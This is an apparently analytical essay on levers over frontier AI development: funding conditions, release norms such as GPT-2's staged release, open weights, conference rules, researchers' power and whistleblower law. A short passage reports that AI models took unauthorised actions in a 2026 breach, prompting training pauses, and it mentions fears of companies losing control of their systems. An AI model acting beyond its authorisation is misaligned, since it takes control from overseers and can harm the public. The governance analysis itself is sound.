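For the university with $50 million in NIH grants, a 5% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $2.5 million, probably more than it costs to run a biosafety committee. For an AI company with a $200 million government contract, the same risk is an expected loss of $10 million. Writing reports and answering officials' questions would cost the company much less than that, and an outside audit might too, but a pause would cost more. OpenAI's computing was expected to cost nearly $1 billion a week in 2026, so leaving just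 over 1% of it idle for one week would cost more than $10 million.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the formula omits reputation. Other customers might leave a company that the government had dropped for lying about safety. Still, the calculation suggests asking frontier developers for information, which public money might buy, rather than restraint, which it is very unlikely to buy.

### Do conditions burden the wrong people?

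Critics can fairly object that funding conditions create paperwork for academics, who rarely build frontier models, and leave the companies that do build them unaffected. The paperwork could even strengthen those companies, because an academic who faces a long review before using a publicly funded computer may instead accept free computing credits from a company or take a job there.

Two features of the NIH rules would reduce this problem. Exemptions for low-risk work would spare most academics the review. A rule that applied regardless of who funded the work would remove the advantage of switching to a company's credits, though it would not stop people from leaving for industry.

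The main reply to the objection is that universities train the people companies hire. Students who have had to think through the risks of a project may go on doing so at work, or at least notice when an employer doesn't. This is plausible, but the Stanford survey covered the design of university projects, not how anyone later behaved at a company. New employees also have little say over release schedules.

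There is better evidence that conditions can spread as a written standard. One funder introduced the DNA guidelines, and other federal agencies adopted them within a few years. If AI funders worked out which experiments need review and what a good incident report contains, legislators and companies could copy rules that had already been tested. That would justify some burden on academics, provided the funders revised rules that didn't work.

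### Investors, insurers and cloud providers

A private investor putting billions of dollars into an AI company can ask for a board seat, regular risk reports or an outside audit, and refusing would lose the company far more money than turning down a government contract. But the investor profits when the company grows quickly. It has good reason to demand protection against lawsuits and theft, and much less reason to demand a delay that would help a competitor. If it demands a delay anyway, the company may find a less demanding investor.

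Insurers could charge less to a company that admits independent evaluators, or refuse to cover one that doesn't. But insurers can exclude AI risks from their policies, and a large developer can choose to bear its own losses. Insurers would have much more influence if the law required frontier developers to carry insurance.

Cloud providers have the most direct control. They know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, even without reading the customer's data, so they could spot a very large training run. They could require the customer to report the run or evaluate the model, and cut off anyone who refused. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement among them would affect much of AI development.

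However, these companies are poorly placed to enforce conditions neutrally. Google is a frontier developer, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in others. Providers also don't want to lose a developer that spends billions of dollars a year, and that developer could move to a provider with weaker conditions. Developers that train on their own chips would escape the conditions entirely, as companies without NIH grants escaped the NIH's conditions in 1976.

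Governments could deal with part of this because they also buy cloud services. A federal cloud contract could require the provider to report very large training runs by any of its customers, just as one NIH grant binds a whole university. Providers would probably accept a duty to report large runs much more readily than a duty to stop them.

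## Do publication and release norms change what gets released?

A release norm is a shared expectation about what researchers should publish and when. It works without a regulator because other people control things that researchers want. Reviewers can favour papers whose authors share their code, and conferences can require it. Peers can praise or mock a release, which affects who gets cited and hired. Websites that host papers and models can refuse to carry them.

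For years nearly all of this pressure favoured openness. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, is based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. It reports that colleagues expected researchers to put the code for their papers online, and often the trained model too. Conference papers brought researchers status and jobs, but gave them no say in how other people used their work. OpenAI departed from this practice in 2019.

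### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a few lines of text into a fairly coherent article. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and abusive posts. In May it called its plan a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch for harm between steps.

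OpenAI's staff were unsure how dangerous GPT-2 was. Some told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic, because they wanted the field to practise caution before its models clearly needed it. They also expected Google to publish something similar soon, and wanted to set the terms of the debate first. According to MIT Technology Review, some other researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt.

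| 2019 | OpenAI released | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Hugging Face holds back its large copy; a Seattle team announces Grover, a similar model, and holds back the largest version |
| June | | A German student says he has copied the full model, then decides not to release it |
| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University release a full-size copy; Nvidia publishes code for a larger model but keeps the weights |
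| September | | Salesforce releases a slightly larger model; the Grover team releases its largest version |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

The case of the German student, Connor Leahy, shows how a norm can spread by persuasion. He had announced that he would release his copy of GPT-2 unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy told him about Russian disinformation campaigns, but this only partly convinced him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group Leahy admired, argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but that the field needed a habit of caution before more dangerous models arrived. Leahy changed his mind at once because he didn't want to be remembered as the first person to break the norm. He told Shevlane that the usual rule was "publish everything or we will make fun of you". His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original,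 so his decision mattered less than he had thought.

On August 20 OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Two days later the Brown students released one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and they used the post's title to tell readers that they could copy it too.

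Each release made the next easier to justify. The Grover team said it released its largest version because similar models were available, and a senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that the copies had contributed to OpenAI's own release decision in November.

### Why some groups held back and others didn't

Large companies mostly followed OpenAI's lead. The Israeli company AI21 did so although it thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger, and Microsoft and Facebook also withheld models. Shevlane argues that they did so because a company can block its researchers' papers and employs lawyers and press officers who worry about bad publicity. A university has little power to stop a professor or student from publishing. The roughly 1,000 papers at one big conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, so no small group of managers could have decided what was released.

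A norm that everyone has to follow is less likely to hold as the number of groups grows. Suppose n groups can copy a model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all of them do is 0.9^n, which is 53% for six groups and 4% for 30. Real groups influence one another, as Leahy's case shows, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest that reducing the number of groups able to copy a model may help more than trying a little harder to persuade each one.

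Google increased that number. Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud service. Google gave Leahy free computing power that he valued at about $43,000, and gave the Brown students about $500,000 worth, most of which they said they wasted. One of the students told Shevlane that Google wanted people to build large models on its own chips, since anyone who continued the work would then have to pay to use them. Google's cloud team asked the students to release their model quietly. A few months later, Google's researchers followed the norm and withheld the weights of their own chatbot, partly over safety concerns, even though the company had given free computing power to people who broke it.

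OpenAI also gave outside researchers a reason to make copies by choosing only four research groups as partners. The Grover team asked for access and learned it could use a smaller version through a demonstration page, without the weights or control over how the model picked its words. The Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 and couldn't get it either. Both groups built their own models. A norm of restraint would probably hold better if researchers with a serious project could get access to models that aren't released to everyone.

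Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed a downloadable equivalent of the full model by about four to seven months. During that time, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. OpenAI reported that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model seemed to add little, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. However, Cornell had private access to the models, so it could have done this survey without any public release. Only monitoring for misuse depended on releasing the model in stages. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

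### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. From June 2020, people it approved could send requests to the model through an API. This is an early example of structured access, which *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) defines as giving outsiders a degree of access designed for specific goals. Because users don't hold a copy of the model, the company can allow some uses and refuse others, monitor what customers do, and change the rules as it learns.

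A staged release ends with the model publicly available, while structured access can continue until someone else builds an equivalent. GPT-3 took far more computing power to train than GPT-2, so fewer groups could copy it. BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, came out in July 2022, roughly two years after the GPT-3 API opened. An international group of researchers trained it on a French public supercomputer, and it was generally weaker than GPT-3.

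According to Shevlane, structured access made it easier for outside researchers to study the model than GPT-2's small partnership programme had. But it also made them dependent on the company's permission.

### How much delay is left in 2026?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. They sometimes restrict access further. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a leading index of model ability in October 2026, only selected users could try it, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Governments can also restrict access, as the American government did with Anthropic's models in June.

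Other developers release their models' weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed ones by some months. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it pitched as an American alternative to Chinese models (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026). Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

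These developers have good commercial reasons to break a norm of restraint. A company that is behind can win users by giving away what the leaders charge for, and Amazon's pitch suggests that one open release can prompt another.

The delay was four to seven months for GPT-2 and about two years for GPT-3, and is now some months. Norms don't account for all of this. The cost of computing and leading developers' trade secrets probably explain most of today's delay, and those developers would withhold their weights for commercial reasons even if nobody worried about misuse.

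A delay of a few months can still be valuable if someone uses it. If a new model is very good at finding security holes, its developer can give it first to the people who maintain important software, so that they can fix many of the holes before attackers can download a similar model. The same delay helps much less with a danger that has no quick fix, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

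### The argument over open weights

The main argument for open weights is that they allow scrutiny no company can prevent, such as the independent tests of Llama 2, and let other teams repeat a test on exactly the same model. Open weights also spread the benefits of AI to people who can't afford the leading companies' products or don't want to depend on them.

The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that the release can't be undone. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model behind an API can patch it or switch it off. Once people have copies of the weights, they can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer can't easily see what they are doing. This matters most when the risk is uncertain, because a developer that keeps its weights this year can still release them next year.

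Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought that withholding a model was the greater danger, because attackers would eventually build their own and researchers would have no defences ready. His team found that Grover was good at detecting the fake news it wrote. But another researcher told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. The value of releasing a model depends largely on whether a defence is possible. OpenAI's best detector for GPT-2 caught only about 95% of the full model's text. If it also misjudged 5% of genuine text, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

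Zellers's argument is also stronger for giving a model to researchers than for giving it to everyone. Structured access could in principle provide most of the scrutiny without a public release, which can't be reversed. In practice the developer decides who gets access and how much, so many researchers prefer weights they can download.

In 2024, Bateman and colleagues brought 18 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations to a partial agreement. The group tentatively judged that it lacked compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model it clearly shouldn't have. It also agreed that some future models would need more caution, including staged release or structured access. The judgement about past releases is now weak evidence about risk, because models have become far more capable since.

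One recommendation is to judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already get. This is sensible for a single decision, but less so when many developers follow it. Once one company releases a model, releasing a similar one adds almost no risk, so the next company can release a slightly more dangerous model and still add little. A long series of such releases, each defensible on its own, could put a very dangerous model online.

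### Ethics statements at NeurIPS

A conference can enforce a norm more directly than peers can, because it can reject a paper. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a broader-impact statement on the possible benefits and harms of their work to society. Authors whose work was theoretical could write that they foresaw no consequences. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review.

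The requirement produced thousands of statements, but many were brief or vague, and authors were generally more willing to describe benefits than harms. Some authors were unsure what to write because the instructions were open-ended. Of more than 9,000 papers submitted that year, the conference rejected only a handful on ethical grounds. In 2021 NeurIPS kept the ethics review but replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed possible negative effects. Answering no was not in itself grounds for rejection.

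Shevlane calls this kind of reform teaching an old dog new tricks, since it adds a judgement about risk to a system designed to judge scientific merit. One obstacle he identifies is authors' incentive to avoid controversial topics. An author who wants a paper accepted has little reason to explain how someone could use it to hurt people. Another obstacle he identifies is the gap between research and its applications. Most papers make a small technical improvement whose effects depend on what others build with it, so a reviewer can rarely identify a particular paper as dangerous. Authors may also have posted the paper online before submitting it, in which case rejection would not keep the work from anyone.

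### New rules at arXiv and STOC

Research institutions have acted more decisively on a problem that threatens their own work, the growing number of papers written with AI. arXiv, the largest website for preprints (papers posted before peer review), received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On October 1 arXiv announced a limit of two submissions per person per month, which it called a stopgap, and applied it the same day. In May it had announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated work they obviously haven't checked, as 404 Media reported.

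Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month can't show whether the cap slowed the growth. The blogger telescoper (2026) immediately noticed an obvious loophole, which is that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. Avasthi (2026) objects that even rejected papers count towards the limit, and that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science gets published each month. That is a fair complaint from someone who uses AI to do good work quickly, but moderators can't read an unlimited number of papers.

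STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed more of its rules. Its 99-member programme committee voted on them after long debates, as STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* recounts. For the 2027 conference:

- Each author can appear on at most five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and the organisers post every submission publicly.
- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
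- Authors and reviewers can use AI but have to disclose it.

The video requirement is the most original of these rules. The committee wants speakers who can answer questions about their papers, and AI can now solve an important problem for someone who doesn't understand the solution. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The videos stay private, so other researchers can't use them to judge whether the authors understand their work.

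STOC also first told authors in its call for papers to post their submissions on arXiv themselves, then revised the rules so that the organisers post them. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. The public list shows 1,665, about twice the earlier number. The new rules didn't prevent that increase, though it might have been larger without them.

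arXiv and STOC could act within months because each controls something authors want and needs nobody else's permission to change the terms. A conference could use the same power on AI companies, for example by refusing papers about a model unless independent reviewers can test it. That would work on a company that wants its researchers to have published papers, perhaps to help it recruit. A company that announces its results in a blog post could ignore the rule.

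## How much power do researchers employed by AI companies have?

A frontier developer needs its own researchers to train a model, whereas it can ignore a conference or give up a government contract. Researchers who think the company is doing something dangerous can raise concerns internally, tell outsiders, or leave.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of the choice between leaving an organisation, which he calls exit, and trying to change it, which he calls voice. Voice can mean complaining to a manager or to a newspaper. Managers listen more to people who could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty can keep them there long enough for their complaints to have an effect.

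Hirschman also noticed that leaving doesn't always get a person away from the problem. A business can avoid a bad railway by sending its goods by road, but a researcher who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds. Hirschman expected people in this position to resign in protest and keep opposing the organization from outside, as several AI researchers did in 2026.

### What strengthens and weakens staff power

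Staff at AI companies get most of their power from having scarce skills, but those most worried about safety may have the least power. A company loses weeks if the engineers who keep a large training run going walk out, but it may still release its next model on time if a safety researcher does. Staff will lose power if AI takes over more of the research.

Researchers without scarce skills can still gain influence through public attention, since a resignation can embarrass a company even if it doesn't slow the company's work. The law can also help by penalizing companies that punish people for speaking up.

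Equity, by contrast, gives AI companies a hold over their researchers. The companies pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's to keep) over several years. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a value that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). At $2 trillion, 0.001% of the company would be worth $20 million. A stake that size gives an employee a strong reason not to alarm investors, and a strong reason to stay if the shares haven't vested. A listing could eventually weaken this hold, because staff who have sold their shares can afford to leave.

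Confidentiality agreements limit what staff can prove. A former employee can usually say that a company is reckless, but not publish the internal test results that would show it. The terms vary. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, negotiated his before joining. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says that he needs approval to write about his work there but can otherwise publish his own views on AI. He also planned to accept equity, and acknowledged that this created a conflict of interest.

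### From Project Maven to the "right to warn"

In 2018 Google staff learned that their company was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

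This was an impressive result for signatories who made up less than 5% of the workforce. But Google gave up little, because the contract was tiny by its standards, and other contractors carried on the work. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of staff after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons, which had lasted less than seven years and which staff had no means of enforcing. Five months later it won one of the Defense Department's $200 million AI contracts.

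OpenAI's staff won a much bigger victory in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

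This shows that researchers can overrule a company's directors if nearly all the researchers threaten to leave and have somewhere to go. But Altman's dismissal had also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so employees had a financial reason to sign the letter. If they demanded that a profitable model be delayed, they would be acting against their financial interests. Staff power also doesn't necessarily favour caution, since the board that OpenAI's staff defeated was a non-profit board whose job was to put the company's mission before its profits.

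In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Within about a week of the report, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested shares and released most former staff from the agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the terms.

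The "right to warn" letter came out on June 4. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
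- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had announced the end of its non-disparagement terms 12 days before this letter, so press coverage and Kokotajlo's refusal deserve more of the credit for that change. The letter did help put staff protection on the political agenda. In July, senators asked Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024).

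Former staff have also appealed to officials who already had legal power over a company. Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* describes how, in 2025, a group of them and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. That May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said that its non-profit would keep control. Elon Musk was also suing over the plan, so the former staff were only part of the pressure.

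### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly because of similar concerns. But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, then its best public model.

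At the end of August, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that politicians won't restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 9 attracted far more attention. He left two months before any of his equity vested, so nobody could easily accuse him of promoting the company's shares. His post had more than 115 million views, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026). Coxon called Anthropic's safety work sincere but thought competition forced the company to cut corners.

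Two senior colleagues supported Coxon without leaving Anthropic, which was unusual. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their support would have made it hard for the company to dismiss Coxon as an uninformed junior employee.

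Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels had both resigned from Google DeepMind within a week. Chughtai warned that AI might be advancing faster than research on making it safe, and Engels thought that advanced systems could do serious harm within five years.

*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that grew further when the companies' chief executives called for a slowdown. Altman made his promise to outside evaluators three days after Coxon's post. The timing suggests the resignation mattered, but METR's report on the breach had appeared only two weeks earlier, so it is impossible to say how much.

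### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang managed programmes on the safety team. According to the three, Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

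OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

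The three researchers published their reply on October 8 and gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
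- Wang said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three cases may have different explanations, since Wang's email access has no obvious connection with METR. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to discuss individuals, but it could still publish the rules on what staff may tell an evaluator. Without published rules, a cautious employee will probably say as little as possible.

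The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict evaluators' access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI memo "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November, so it did not end its work with METR. The effect on ordinary conversation between employees and evaluators is harder to measure. The limits on Apollo Research's conversations with staff may be unrelated to the dismissals, but the dismissals give employees another reason not to approach an evaluator.

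### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish certain people for reporting certain things to certain recipients. A disclosure is usually unprotected if the law doesn't cover the person making it, the information disclosed, or the recipient.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | United States: proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
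| Who is protected | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could allow theft |
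| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| Help if the employer retaliates | A lawsuit, court orders and legal fees | Remedies under national law; the employer must show that it had another reason | Reinstatement and double back pay |

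SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and brief their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53's weakness is that it protects few employees and lists few recipients for their disclosures. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably wouldn't have counted as someone responsible for managing catastrophic risk. Korbak might have, but the law doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR among those he could safely tell. An older California law protects all employees who report lawbreaking to the government, but it doesn't help if the company has broken no law.

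The EU's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began on August 2, 2026. It is the only one of the three that lets a worker go public if the authorities take no appropriate action, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. A researcher in San Francisco may struggle to use it because it operates through the national laws of EU countries.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover dangers that break no law, including those outside California's narrow definition of a catastrophic risk. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to make employees waive these rights.

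Even this bill would leave out much of what worried researchers in 2026. A company might cut its testing period from six weeks to one because a rival is about to release a model. This may be legal if it hasn't committed to a particular period in its safety framework. An employee who thinks the cut is reckless would have to show that it poses a "specific" danger, even though nobody has had time to look for one. Coxon's main complaint, that competition makes every company careless, is even more general. It's difficult to write a law that protects such warnings without also protecting anyone who leaks a trade secret and calls it a risk. One solution would be to let staff take confidential concerns to an approved independent body, as the "right to warn" signatories proposed.

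### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On October 8, the same day as the three researchers' letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that staff have more information and resources than the public and may be able to do good with them, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the company's main goal of shipping the next model. He also rejects the argument that a company must build superintelligence before a less responsible rival or China does. Bengio is openly recruiting as well as giving advice, since he wants researchers to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. LawZero had just received more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

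Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, writes in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) that people who expect to influence a frontier company from inside are "deluded".

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued for staying at AI companies in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks that if everyone worried about AI left, progress would slow only slightly, because other people would take over most of the money and talent, and the companies would have fewer staff trying to make the models safe. He also argued that a frontier company can develop cheap safety measures that its rivals copy, and gather evidence about dangerous models that outsiders could not. Karnofsky has an unusually large stake in the question because he is married to Anthropic's president, who co-founded the company.

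Part of Karnofsky's argument has held up poorly. He said that many companies didn't want to slow down and would celebrate if Anthropic did. But by autumn 2026, both Altman and Amodei were telling the UN Security Council much the same thing as Bengio. If they meant it, pressure from current or former staff might now achieve more than Karnofsky expected. Bengio doubts that they did, because the companies kept racing.

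Some researchers stay at AI companies so that they can give a warning when it matters most. They need to see the decisive evidence to do this, but a company may restrict it to a few senior people as the stakes rise. They can probably give such a warning only once, and the evidence may be as ambiguous as METR's was at Anthropic. Researchers who leave can still use what they have learned. Benton may well make more difference at METR than he did at Anthropic, because METR is so small.

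Bengio and Karnofsky agree that AI is dangerous and that slower development would be better. They disagree mainly about whether safety-minded insiders change their companies' decisions. A mass departure would remove one of the few existing checks on AI development if insiders often do, but if they rarely do, they are lending their companies their skills and reputation for little in return.

The public record suggests that researchers employed by AI companies have modest influence over them. Staff have won changes that cost a company little, such as dropping a small contract or some harsh legal terms. They have had much less success in getting companies to accept expensive restraints. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but dissolved the team within a year. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026)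 notes that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. Carlsmith, who chose to work there, is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost.

This record is biased, because outsiders rarely hear when an employee quietly persuades a manager to delay a release. Better evidence would come from comparing what safety staff recommended before each major training run or release with what the company then did. Companies presumably have many of the documents needed for this comparison, and an embedded evaluator with access to them could publish how often the company followed the recommendations, without revealing trade secrets.

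## Can researchers across institutions act together?

An AI company can usually replace one researcher who refuses to do something dangerous, but it would struggle to replace hundreds at once. In 2023, OpenAI's board agreed to reinstate Sam Altman as CEO after most of the company's employees threatened to quit. Those employees, however, had a financial interest in his return. Researchers who hold back from risky work, by contrast, give up results, and sometimes money, for a benefit that everyone shares.

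Suppose 100 groups are developing a risky method. A group that stops loses results worth 10 units to it, and makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 unit to every group. A group that stops alone therefore loses 10 and gains 1, but if all 100 stop, each loses 10 and gains 100. Every group would prefer that to all of them continuing, but each would do better still by continuing while the other 99 stop.

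One rival who carries on may also wipe out most of the benefit of others stopping. If the danger is that somebody builds a system nobody can control, 99 groups that stop may only delay it while the hundredth continues. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of frontier developers, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so even people who direct the research say they face this problem.

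### How one person can change the outcome

People's decisions to act often depend on how many others they see acting. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

A square holds 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person.

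The general rule is a short equation. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

The process stops when r = F(r). Small differences can also matter in less artificial crowds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. The equation predicts that about four people will join if the standard deviation is 12, and nearly everyone will if it is 13.

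What a group does therefore doesn't reliably show what its members want. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first square and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. Similarly, most researchers may have wanted a call for restraint to succeed even if it failed.

Thresholds also depend on what people have to lose. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to be slower to strike than those with it, and the same is probably true of doctoral students and of employees whose shares haven't vested. Real people don't follow their thresholds as exactly as the model assumes, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. Someone with a threshold of 2 may occasionally act after seeing only one other person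 do so, which is enough to restart the chain.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A public pledge helps people find out how many others agree with them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. But if signing commits people at once, a pledge can stall in the same way as the riot.

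A conditional pledge avoids this, because it binds nobody until enough people have signed. In the crowd that stalled, the thresholds were 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99. If the pledge takes effect at three signatures, the person with threshold 0 can sign, and so can both people with threshold 2, since each will act if two others do. Once those three act, the person with threshold 3 joins, and eventually everyone does. A pledge that took effect at two signatures would have failed, because only the person with threshold 0 would act with just one other person.

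An organiser could keep the names secret until the pledge takes effect, which would protect employees from retaliation if it never did. A count of signatures is too simple a trigger for AI, because a researcher at Anthropic might agree to stop if their counterparts at OpenAI and Google did, but not if 10,000 academics did. The trigger would have to name particular companies, or a share of the world's computing power. Somebody would also have to check that the signatories had stopped, which outsiders can't do without access to the companies.

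### The moratorium of 1974

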